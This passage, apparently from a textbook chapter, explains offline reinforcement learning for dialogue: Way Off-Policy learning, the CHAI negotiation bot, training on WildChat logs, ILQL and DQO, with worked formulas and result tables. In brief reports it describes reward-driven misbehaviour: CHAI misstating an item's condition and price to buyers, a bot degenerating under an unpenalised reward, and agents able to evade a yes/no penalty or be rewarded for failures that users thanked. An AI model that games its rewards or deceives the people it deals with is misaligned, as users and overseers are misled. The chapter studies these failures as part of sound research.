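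The method also makes the targets pessimistic by using dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. During training, the network that supplies the targets runs five times, with a different part switched off each time, and the lowest of the five estimates becomes the target. Estimates of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 give a target of 1.8, while estimates of 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5 give a target of 0.5, even though their average is slightly higher. This takes fewer resources than keeping several separate networks. But it protects against overestimation only where the passes disagree, and five passes through one network may share the same error.

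For comparison, the researchers adapted batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline method for continuous actions such as a robot's movements. Their discrete version draws candidate tokens from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest Q-value.

### What the raters found

The 2019 experiment used 14,232 pairs of user input and bot reply, and 90 paid raters tested the resulting bots in live conversations of at least three turns. For the 2020 experiment, the researchers started with 46,061 pairs and kept 45,179 after removing profanity, invalid inputs and one-character replies. 80 raters then talked to the bots for at least six turns. In both studies, raters scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, so totals range from 5 to 35. The last two columns of the table give the votes and the rewards from user reactions in 2020, in standard deviations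 from the mean.

| Model | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 | Votes, 2020 | User reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 18.59 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Discrete BCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Batch Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Batch Q-learning, dropout minimum | 11.07 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| KL penalty, ordinary Q | 13.98 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, soft Q | 14.67 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

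In 2019, a bot trained by batch Q-learning without a KL penalty learned to ask a question every turn and to fill every utterance to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Its policy moved steadily further from the pretrained model during training. The KL penalty prevented this in the other bots, which wrote recognisable English and became more polite and cheerful.

By itself, the dropout minimum lowered the total slightly in the 2019 experiments and raised it slightly in the 2020 experiments, with both changes within the margin of error. In these experiments, keeping the chatbot close to a good language model helped far more than using pessimistic targets.

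None of the trained bots in the table matched the pretrained model. Jaques and colleagues mentioned in a 2019 footnote that training had improved users' reactions but not the quality ratings. The appendix to the 2020 paper gives the pretrained model's score in that earlier experiment as 18.59. In both years, the gap is too large to be noise. In 2020 it was widest for diversity, where the better KL-penalised bot scored 2.65 and the pretrained model 4.05. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log led the bots to repeat the few kinds of talk that had earned high rewards. They also acknowledge that the rewards don't capture everything that makes a conversation good. This resembles overoptimisation, except that the reactions came from real people and only the formula that turned them into a reward was a proxy.

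The researchers also trained bots on one reward at a time. In 2019 the bot trained on votes scored 13.00 and the one trained on user sentiment scored 15.40. Jaques and colleagues concluded that votes were too rare to train on well. The 2020 results support this less clearly. The vote-trained bot came third of eight with 14.53, although it received no more upvotes than the others. The best of the eight, with 15.48, was trained only to avoid repetition. All eight did better than the soft-Q bot trained on the combined reward.

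### Choosing among a language model's proposals

CHAI learned from CraigslistBargain, a set of 6,682 advertisements from a classified-ads site, with conversations in which paid workers played buyer and seller. CHAI plays the seller. Its reward is ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection.

Verma and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the transcripts, with each price replaced by a placeholder. They then trained a small separate network as the Q-function. After each buyer message, GPT-2 generates five utterances and the program draws five prices, normally between 70% and 100% of the last offer. The Q-function scores all 25 combinations, and CHAI samples one with probability proportional to exp(Q), because always taking the highest score made the bot's replies too uniform.

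The simplest version, proposal sampling, uses the same idea in training. The Bellman target takes the maximum over a few utterances proposed by GPT-2, so the Q-function never has to estimate the value of arbitrary strings. To save computing time, the researchers generated five utterances in advance for each logged step and reused them.

The second version adds a penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers high values unless they belong to logged actions:

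loss = (Q(s, a) − target)² + α · [log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the logged action, the sum runs over possible actions a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the logged reply has a Q-value of 1 and the only alternative has a Q-value of 3, the alternative's share of the sum is 88%. The penalty then lowers the alternative's value with a gradient of size 0.88α and raises the logged reply's value with a gradient of the same size. If the alternative's value falls to −1, the size drops to 0.12α. Meanwhile, the squared error keeps the logged reply's value close to its target. But the penalty would lower the alternative's value even if 3 were its true value. Implicit language Q-learning applies a similar penalty to individual tokens.

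The third version is based on behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC). It trains a network to propose prices with high Q-values, with a KL penalty for departing from a simple model of the logged prices. The Bellman target then uses the average value of the proposals instead of their maximum. The penalty applies only to the price, and the utterances still come directly from GPT-2.

Each version negotiated 200 times with each of five simulated buyers. Revenue is the average sale price as a fraction of the list price, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

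| Seller | Deals closed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| CHAI, proposal sampling | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI, conservative Q-learning | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI, behaviour-regularised | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Best earlier system | 80.4% | 0.66 |

The earlier system retrieves ready-made sentences to carry out hand-designed moves, such as greeting or making a counter-offer, whereas CHAI needs no list of moves. Verma and colleagues conclude that the choice among CHAI's three versions matters much less than having a Q-function select from a language model's proposals. That holds for revenue, but the version using conservative Q-learning closed noticeably more deals, mainly with the two toughest buyers. CHAI's hand-set price range may account for some of its gain over GPT-2 alone, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the Q-function.

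Sixteen volunteers then held two negotiations with each of three bots. They gave CHAI with proposal sampling 15.84 points out of 20, GPT-2 alone 12.84 and a version of the earlier system 11.25. CHAI and GPT-2 scored similarly on fluency, at 4.31 and 4.06 out of 5, as expected since GPT-2 writes the sentences for both. They differed more on coherence, at 3.91 and 2.66. The ratings reflect the volunteers' impressions of the bots and don't measure how well the bots bargained.

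The results depended heavily on the reward. In a test of 50 negotiations per version, a bot rewarded only for the sale price asked for 96% of the list price on average, closed 34% of its deals and earned revenue of 0.29. A bot rewarded only for reaching a deal, at any price, earned 0.55. Neither reward measured honesty. In one transcript CHAI tells a buyer that a router has a small scratch and later says it isn't scratched. In another it asks $66 for furniture that it then says cost $65 new.

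### Two ways of staying near natural language

Way Off-Policy learning changes the language model's own probabilities and applies a KL penalty to the change. CHAI leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and chooses among five of its samples. It can only pick an utterance that was sampled, so no utterance's probability can rise more than fivefold. If GPT-2 perfectly matched the probabilities in the recorded conversations, the coverage coefficient for a single utterance, leaving prices aside, would be at most 5. A KL penalty sets no such limit, because a large enough estimated reward can outweigh the penalty for any increase in probability.

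Improvement is also limited because the Q-function can only choose among replies that GPT-2 samples. If GPT-2 would write an excellent reply 1% of the time, five samples would include one only 4.9% of the time, however highly the Q-function would rate it. Sampling more replies would help, but each response would take longer to produce.

Discrete BCQ also chooses among a language model's samples, yet it did badly in both of Jaques and colleagues' experiments. They attribute this to its Q-network drifting away from the pretrained model and giving unreliable values to ordinary language. Choosing one token at a time probably contributed. Choosing between two samples can double a token's probability, so over 30 tokens it can raise the probability of a sequence by a factor of about a billion. CHAI chooses only once per utterance. The BCQ and CHAI experiments also used different language models,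 tasks and rewards, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from choosing per token rather than per utterance.

### Logs of deployed assistants

Much larger logs now exist, such as WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for sharing them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify WildChat's user messages. Only 1.25% expressed praise, so explicit approval is scarce here, as votes were on Jaques and colleagues' website. But 26.51% retried a request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail.

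Training a model to imitate recorded conversations can make it much worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the assistant's replies in filtered WildChat conversations. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the recorded replies came from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

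Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses the user's next message as a hint. The current model processes a logged reply twice, once with the original conversation and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. A token's advantage is its log-probability with the follow-up minus its log-probability without it. If a user asked for a one-word answer, got a sentence and complained, the extra words become less likely when the prompt includes the complaint. A token whose probability falls from 40% to 10% has an advantage of −1.39, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. When the follow-up changes the subject, the advantages are mostly close to zero.

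The method needs no reward model and no recorded probabilities, although the researchers acknowledge that training on other models' replies introduces bias. They trained on about 14,000 conversations. Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score rose to 46.1%, but the model got slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The larger Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% with conversations selected for feedback, but only to 50.7% with a random sample of WildChat.

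Jin and colleagues turn users' complaints into preference pairs. A model rewrites the disputed reply using the user's feedback, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, beat the original ChatGPT replies in 32.5% of an AI judge's comparisons. Training on rewrites made without the feedback raised its win rate to 46.3%, and using the feedback raised it to 52.0%, so the feedback accounts for less than a third of the gain. Filtering out poor data with reward models mattered more than the feedback. Without this filtering, a gain of 23.4 points shrank to 2.5, so the method still depends heavily on a learned reward.

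Praise is also an unreliable training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users sometimes praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Feedback is hard to detect, too, and GPT-4o-mini identified only 36% of the feedback messages in conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers then used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models to favour replies that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints. With WildChat data, Vicuna's score on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 26.0 to 24.3, while Mistral's rose from −19.0 to 11.7.

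The errors can build up if training on logs becomes routine. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated small assistants that worked by day and were fine-tuned each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. One judge, a separate model that interpreted users' reactions, counted polite thanks as success, and three of five assistants collapsed after training on failed attempts on the first night. A sentiment reward could easily make the same mistake. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, assistants tended to end up worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81).

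Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five assistants trained with it stayed close to the level of assistants trained on true outcomes. But the judge accepted few examples, and by day 60 performance had fallen to the level of assistants that judged their own work. In a customer-service task, users couldn't see whether the assistant had carried out their request. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

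## Implicit language Q-learning, step by step

CHAI kept strange text out of its value targets by having GPT-2 propose replies during training. Snell and colleagues introduced implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022). Unlike CHAI, ILQL generates no text during training. It trains one model to imitate the logged data and another to estimate the value of each possible next token, and combines them only when generating text. ILQL adapts implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) and tested on simulated robots.

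### A maximum over logged actions

Ordinary Q-learning puts the highest estimated value over all next actions into its target, which is how overestimated values of untested actions spread. A safer target would take the maximum only over actions that the behaviour policy might take:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ in the data of Q(s′, a′)]

In text, this maximum is hard to compute directly. Most conversation histories occur once in the logged data, with one next token, so there is nothing to take a maximum over. IQL instead trains a value network V to predict a high value among those that the logged actions tend to have in similar states. It does so with expectile regression, a lopsided version of least squares:

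loss = τ · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² if Q(s, a) is at least V(s), and (1 − τ) · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² otherwise

With τ = 0.5, estimates that are too low and too high count equally, and V settles at the average. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so V settles nearer the top. The listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this by changing one line of a squared-error loss.

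Suppose that half the logged actions in a state have a Q-value of 0 and half have a Q-value of 1. At the minimum of the loss, the upward and downward pulls on V balance:

τ · (1 − V) = (1 − τ) · V

The solution is V = τ, so τ = 0.9 gives a value of 0.9. If a share p of the actions has a Q-value of 1, the same calculation gives

V / (1 − V) = τ / (1 − τ) · p / (1 − p)

When only 1% of the actions are good, V is 0.08 at τ = 0.9 and 0.50 at τ = 0.99. An expectile therefore gives a rare good action less credit than a maximum would. This limits the effect of a value that is high by mistake, but it also makes V too low when the high value is real.

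Kostrikov and colleagues proved that V never decreases as τ rises, never exceeds the value of the best action in the data, and approaches that value as τ approaches 1. The proof assumes that the networks fit their targets exactly. In practice, a τ close to 1 makes training harder because a few high values dominate the loss.

IQL uses a separate V because applying the asymmetric loss directly to the Bellman targets would overvalue actions that occasionally have lucky outcomes. Suppose a bot has only one possible reply, and the customer buys 10% of the time after hearing it. If a purchase counts as 1 and no purchase as 0, the 0.9 expectile of the outcomes is 0.50, five times the true value. IQL instead fits Q to the outcomes with ordinary squared error, which gives 0.10, and then takes the expectile of Q over actions to get V. With only one action, V is also 0.10.

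This separation is less reliable in conversation, where a long history seldom occurs twice. The Q-network can average out luck only by giving similar histories similar values. If it memorises individual outcomes instead, lucky replies get high Q-values, which raise V as if those replies were good choices.

### Networks and data

ILQL starts with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the logged conversations. The resulting model, π_β, estimates the behaviour policy's probability for each next token. (The β in π_β is only a label, separate from the number β used later in decoding.)

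A second language model, with its own weights, estimates values. At each position it turns the text so far into a vector, which small networks called heads convert into estimates. One head outputs V, a single number. Two Q heads each output one number for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2. A third network, the target network, is a slowly updated copy of the value model. V is trained on the target network's Q-values, which keeps V from following every fluctuation in the current Q heads.

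The state is the history h, which is all the text so far, and the action a is the next token. In the paper's official code, Sea-Snell's *Implicit Language Q Learning*, each record is a list of alternating utterances. Only the agent's utterances carry a reward, because the agent did not choose the other party's. The code can also reward individual tokens, but the experiments set that reward to 0, so rewards arrive only at the end of a turn.

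As in Way Off-Policy learning, the state after the last token of an agent utterance is the start of the agent's next utterance. An implementation therefore needs to record which positions hold agent tokens and where each conversation ends.

### One training step

For each agent token in a batch of logged conversations, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the Bellman target y = r + γ · V(h′), where h′ is the next state. If the conversation has ended, use y = r.
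2. Train both Q heads to predict y for the logged token, using squared error.
3. Look up the logged token's value in both target Q heads, take the smaller, and train V towards it with the expectile loss.
4. Add the small conservative Q-learning (CQL) term described below.
5. Update the value model, then move the target network a little way towards it.

The full loss for one token is

(Q₁(h, a) − y)² + (Q₂(h, a) − y)² + L_τ(min(Q̂₁(h, a), Q̂₂(h, a)) − V(h)) + α · CQL

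where L_τ is the expectile loss and the hats mark the target network. The target y and the hatted values count as constants, so no gradient flows through them.

Suppose the logged token earns no immediate reward, V(h′) is 0.50 and γ is 0.99. Then y is 0.495. If the Q heads predict 0.60 and 0.40, the update lowers the first and raises the second. If the target heads give 0.62 and 0.48, V's target is the smaller value, 0.48. A current V of 0.40 is too low by 0.08, and with τ = 0.9 its squared error gets a weight of 0.9. A V of 0.56 would be too high by the same amount, but its squared error would get a weight of only 0.1, so the correction would be a ninth as strong. Taking the smaller of the two target values has the same purpose as the dropout minimum in Jaques and colleagues' chatbots.

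Only the CQL term uses the Q-values of tokens that are missing from the log, and it pushes them down. The target for Q contains V, and V is trained only on the Q-values of logged tokens, so an overestimate for an unseen token does not directly enter any training target. It can still have an indirect effect because all the estimates share the same network weights.

The speed of the target update needs care when moving settings between libraries, because AgileRL and the open-source library trlx both call it alpha but set it very differently. AgileRL's *Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL)* moves the target by 0.5% of the remaining difference at each update, so about 138 updates would close half of a fixed gap. By default, trlx moves the target by 99% of the difference, but only once every set number of steps.

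trlx also departs from the paper's design to save memory. Its value heads sit on top of the language model itself, and only the heads have target copies. Training the values therefore changes the model that writes the text, and trlx adds a weighted imitation loss that keeps training the model on the logged tokens. Sea-Snell's recommended procedure is to train the imitation model first and then set the weight of this loss to 0, though the code can also train both together.

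### The CQL term

The Bellman loss does not constrain the Q-values of tokens that never follow a given history in the data. To keep those values low, ILQL adds the penalty from CHAI's second version, but applies it to single tokens and sums over the whole vocabulary. The penalty is then identical to the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, with Q-values in place of the usual next-token scores. An implementer can pass each Q head's output and the logged token to a standard cross-entropy function, then add the results for the two heads.

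The weight α has to be small because this term raises the Q-values of frequent tokens regardless of outcomes. On its own, it would turn the Q head into another imitation model. A token that makes up 90% of the data would get a Q-value 2.2 higher than one that makes up 10%, even if both led to the same result. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a gap of 2.2 would outweigh any real difference. When a state has a single logged token, the term can raise that token's Q-value above its Bellman target by at most α/2, which is 0.005 for α = 0.01 and 0.5 for α = 1.

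### Decoding

ILQL never trains a separate policy. To choose each token, it adjusts the imitation model's probabilities:

π(a | h) ∝ π_β(a | h) · exp(β · (Q(h, a) − V(h)))

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger β gives the values more influence, whereas it had the opposite effect in the earlier formula for advantage-weighted regression, where β was a divisor. The two methods aim at the same kind of policy, but advantage-weighted regression trains a model to reproduce it, while ILQL lets a developer change β after training.

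| Token | Probability under π_β | Advantage | Multiplier at β = 2 | Probability at β = 2 | Probability at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

At β = 2, token B is still the most likely, because it was three times as common as C to begin with. At β = 8, the probabilities depend almost entirely on the values.

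V(h) is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Subtracting it keeps the numbers in a manageable range but does not affect which token the method picks. V matters in training, where it determines how much credit a token gets for the continuations that follow it.

### How unlikely tokens mislead the decoder

Decoding needs Q-values for tokens that may never have followed a similar history, a problem that training avoided. The factor π_β(a | h) gives unlikely tokens little weight, but the exponential of an overestimated advantage can outweigh a small probability. Suppose the imitation model gives 1% of its probability to a tail of thousands of unlikely tokens. All tokens have a true advantage of 0, and only the tail's estimates have errors, which are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 2, the errors multiply the tail's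 total weight by about 7.4 on average, and its share rises from 1% to 6.9%. At β = 3, its share reaches about 48%.

The effect accumulates over a reply. The chance that a 30-token reply contains at least one token from the tail is 26% without the values and 88% at β = 2. Correlated errors would change these figures, but the decoder would still favour unlikely tokens whose values are overestimated.

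One protection is to keep only the imitation model's most likely tokens before applying the values. trlx instead adjusts all the probabilities first and then keeps the 20 highest, so an unlikely token with an overestimated value can displace a sensible one.

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, found that a simple Q head learned poor values for rare tokens. Results improved when they split each Q-value into a value shared by all tokens and an advantage that started at zero. Tokens that rarely appeared in training then kept advantages near zero and had little effect on decoding. Their own method replaces the Q head with a value network that scores the text with each candidate token added, usually for about 20 candidates. This takes more computation per token.

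Han and colleagues also identify a mismatch between ILQL's training and its decoding. The Q-values are trained for a policy optimized only for reward, but the decoder stays near the imitation model. Suppose that after a certain token, 5% of logged continuations are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A decoder with β = 2 would pick a good continuation 28% of the time, so the token's value under that decoder is 0.28. Training with τ = 0.99 gives it a value of 0.84, while τ = 0.9 gives 0.32. In this example, the trained value matches the decoder's exactly if τ/(1 − τ) equals e^β, which for β = 2 means τ = 0.88. Real conversations have longer chains and intermediate rewards, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a very high τ is a poor match for a low β.

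### Single-step and multi-step improvement

Setting τ to 0.5 turns ILQL into a single-step method. V estimates the behaviour policy's average return, and decoding improves on that policy once. With a higher τ, each state's value is based on better-than-average later choices, and the Bellman equation propagates these values back to earlier decisions.

An example adapted from Snell and colleagues shows the difference. A model writes film reviews and receives a higher reward for praise. Its logged data contain two openings. After "The movie was", 30% of reviewers continue with "great", for a reward of 1, and 70% with "awful", for a reward of 0. After "The movie wasn't", 90% continue with "bad", for a reward of 0.6, and 10% with "good", for a reward of 0.

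| τ | Value after "The movie was" | Value after "The movie wasn't" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

A single-step method chooses "wasn't" because reviewers who began that way did better on average. The best available review begins with "was", but "was" gets the higher estimated value only when τ is high enough. At τ = 0.7, the estimate for "wasn't" is still higher.

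Kostrikov and colleagues showed the same effect in a U-shaped maze. Their data contained one perfect route and 99 routes of random moves, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent somewhere random. With single-step training, values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and the policy was poor. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the optimal values. They then ran larger tests with simulated robots, and the total scores from those tests appear below.

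| Method | Locomotion, nine tasks | Ant Maze, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best 10% of records | 666.2 | 134.2 |
| Single-step reinforcement learning | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

The locomotion data contain many near-perfect runs, and the four methods scored about the same. The data for the larger ant mazes contain few or no complete good routes, so a method must join parts of different routes, and the single-step method fell far behind.

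Text may not resemble the maze. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* that writing a single reply offers no paths to join, because the possible texts form a tree. On such problems, they expect ILQL to do about as well as a Decision Transformer, a model trained on replies labelled with their scores and then prompted for a high-scoring one. The film review fits their argument because the data already contain "The movie was great" in full, so filtered fine-tuning would find it without learning any values.

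The word game Wordle is closer to the maze. A player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and after each attempt coloured squares show which letters are right. Different sequences of guesses can leave the player with the same knowledge, so a good opening from one game can be combined with a good ending from another. Snell and colleagues built a Wordle data set to separate single-step from multi-step methods, and compared how the trained agents ranked possible guesses.

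Another data set in Sea-Snell's code shows how a good move can get a low value estimate. It takes games by a strong player and, after each guess, adds ten continuations by a player who picks words the clues have already ruled out. If the strong continuation is worth 1 and the ten bad ones are worth 0, the average value of the position is 0.09, the 0.9 expectile is 0.47, and the 0.99 expectile is 0.91. The strong player's guess is equally good whichever continuation follows, but a single-step method would undervalue it because of the weak player's later guesses.

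Snell and colleagues also used human Wordle results from a collection of over 200,000 Twitter posts. The posts show only the coloured squares, so the code fills in words that could have produced them. The data therefore reflect how quickly people solved the puzzle, but not necessarily the words they guessed.

### Asking questions about a picture

The main dialogue experiment used Visual Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which one person asks about a picture they cannot see and another answers. The trained agent asks the questions, and a simulated partner answers them. The reward depends on how highly the correct picture ranks among the candidates, given what the conversation has revealed.

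Offline training lets developers rescore old conversations for a new purpose. Snell and colleagues, for example, added a penalty for yes/no questions, set to two points per question in the code, and trained on the same dialogues.

The penalty takes effect as soon as the answer arrives, so avoiding it requires little planning, and it is a weak test of multi-step improvement. It is also easy to evade because it applies only when the answer is exactly "yes" or "no", so a question that draws the answer "yes, it is" incurs no penalty. Snell and colleagues tested a stricter version with several rules for matching answers, but that version still depends on the wording of the reply, and an agent can learn to ask questions that this particular partner answers at greater length.

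### Reddit comments and noisy rewards

In the second set of experiments, the agent wrote replies to Reddit comments. For one reward, the agent had to keep toxicity low, as measured by a filter from OpenAI's GPT-3 service that labeled comments 0 (non-toxic), 1 (moderately toxic) or 2 (very toxic). A noisy version of this reward randomly changed every label of 1 to either 0 or 2.

The noise leaves the average label of a moderately toxic comment at 1, but it makes filtering by label unreliable. If 70% of comments are non-toxic, 20% moderately toxic and 10% very toxic, a filter that keeps only comments labelled 0 lets through half of the moderately toxic ones, which make up an eighth of the filtered data. A Q-network trained with squared error can average out the noise if it generalises across similar comments. Snell and colleagues report that ILQL optimised such high-variance, subjective rewards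 effectively.

Snell and colleagues also trained agents to write popular comments, with a reward of +1 for a positive vote total and −1 for a negative one. Real votes exist only for comments that people posted, so they tested the agents' new comments with a model trained to predict the votes. One agent learned from the real votes, and another learned from rewards given by this same model.

The second agent's score is weak evidence that people would like its comments, because the scoring model also supplied its training reward, as in Baheti and colleagues' Reddit experiment. The first agent's score is somewhat more informative because its training did not use the scoring model directly, although the agent and the model both learned from votes in the same collection. The toxicity results have a similar weakness, because one filter supplied both the training rewards and the test scores.

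### Choosing tokens or whole utterances

ILQL can also treat a whole utterance as one action. As in CHAI, the imitation model then generates several candidate utterances, and the learned values are used to choose among them. Sea-Snell's code includes this version, along with CHAI, token-level CQL, a Decision Transformer and Jaques and colleagues' Ψ-learning. Snell and colleagues compared methods on Visual Dialogue and concluded that ILQL optimised dialogue rewards more effectively than earlier approaches.

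Token-level decoding can steer a sentence from the first word towards something the imitation model would seldom write in full, whereas a method that chooses among five samples can return a good reply only if one of the five is good. It also avoids generating several utterances for each reply. However, it needs accurate value estimates for partial sentences, and it can go wrong at every token.

Sodhi and colleagues found ILQL more effective at ranking complete replies from an ordinary fine-tuned model than at writing replies itself, and evaluated it as a ranker. Ranking applies the learned values only to text that the fine-tuned model produced, which removes most of the risk from unlikely tokens. A developer who has already trained ILQL can try ranking without retraining.

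### Settings

The best τ depends on the data. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for the ant mazes and 0.7 for locomotion. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds on IQL, still gives 0.7 as the typical value. AgileRL's default for language models is 0.6, which keeps V fairly close to the average. In the film-review example, a τ of 0.6 would result in the wrong opening.

*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) measured how much IQL's total score fell when its settings changed. Setting τ too high lowered the score by 16.2%, and leaving out reward normalisation lowered it by 17.2%. The scale of the rewards also matters in ILQL, because doubling every reward roughly doubles every advantage, which has the same effect on decoding as doubling β. Doubling the rewards also weakens the CQL term relative to the Bellman loss. A developer who changes the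 reward should therefore retune β, and probably α.

When each token is a step, a discount factor below 1 gives the agent an incentive to write short replies, even if the task does not call for them. With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 61% of its value over 50 tokens but only 13% over 200. Setting γ to 1 removes this incentive, but errors in later value estimates then pass back to earlier tokens without being discounted.

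### When to use ILQL

Snell and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, and simulated partners. It worked at that scale, but the experiments don't show how much it would add to a much stronger imitation model or how people would respond to the agent. Training takes about twice as long as supervised fine-tuning, and the deployed system has to run the value model alongside the imitation model. Later comparisons have been mixed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), for example, the simpler advantage-weighted regression did better than implicit language Q-learning on an assistant data set.

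ILQL makes most sense for conversations or games with several turns, where the result is known only late and good moves are scattered across records that ended badly. It also suits logs of very uneven quality and rewards that are noisy but right on average. The developer needs access to the model's token probabilities and, ideally, a reward based on real outcomes, since ILQL does not correct a learned reward model's errors on the logged replies.

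For single replies with reliable scores, filtered fine-tuning or advantage-weighted regression is easier to train and run than ILQL. Even on multi-turn data, it's worth training ILQL with both τ = 0.5 and a higher value. If the two models perform about equally well, there is little reason to accept the extra instability of a high τ.

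## Learning values for agents and multi-step reasoning

ILQL suits tasks with many steps, late rewards and failed attempts that contain good moves. Other learned value functions are also most likely to be worth the added effort on these tasks, which often include web shopping and software repair. Mathematical solutions are also long and rewarded late, but different solutions seldom share the same intermediate text, so there is less to gain from combining parts of them.

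### Eight games and conversations

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2023) provides eight multi-turn tasks for comparing methods. Five are text games: a maze, a house to explore (Text-Nav), Wordle, chess and chess endgames. The other three are conversations in which the agent plays Twenty Questions, guesses a person's home city or sells a car. Each task comes with logged data for training and a simulator for testing. The game data mix near-optimal play with weaker play. To generate the conversation data, small models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 dialogues talked to each other, producing 100,000 conversations for each guessing game.

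All the trained agents use GPT-2. ILQL and the Monte Carlo method both learn values offline. ILQL learns them by bootstrapping, while the Monte Carlo method trains a model to predict the reward that followed each token in the logged data. Both then use the values to adjust an imitation model's probabilities. PPO trains online, on fresh attempts. Scores in the table are scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible score, 50 is the average in the logged data and 100 is the maximum.

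| Task | Imitation | Filtered imitation | Monte Carlo values | ILQL | Online PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| Text-Nav, location given | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Text-Nav, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
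| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL learned to solve the maze almost perfectly from 1,240 logged runs, only 11% of which reached the goal. When each message gives the agent's position, a value network can match the same spot across different runs and combine the good parts of those runs. This is harder when the position is hidden, and every method scored lower in that setting.

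Monte Carlo values beat ILQL in the endgames and all three conversation tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping is harder to scale to complex text. ILQL's tendency to overvalue lucky replies may also contribute to the gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

### DQO: Q-values in the model's own probabilities

ILQL adds value heads to a language model. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* introduces DQO, which expresses Q-values through the model's existing token probabilities. Direct reward optimisation (DRO) gives each whole reply a target log ratio, and DQO extends this approach to single tokens.

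Under the usual KL-penalised objective, with penalty weight β, every token of the best policy satisfies a soft Bellman condition:

β · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the expected future reward minus the future KL penalty, so the right-hand side is the token's advantage. In one GSM8K solution, DQO's value estimate fell from 0.80 to 0.10 when the model wrote a wrong equation. If a single token caused that drop and β were 0.5, its target log ratio would be −1.4, so its target probability would be about a quarter of its probability under the reference model.

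DQO defines the Q-value as

Q(s, a) = β · log π(a | s) + V(s)

and counts β · log π_ref as part of the reward. The language model supplies the differences between tokens, and a separate value network supplies the overall level. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives two losses:

policy loss = w · (β · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) − [r(s, a) + G(s′) − V(s)])²

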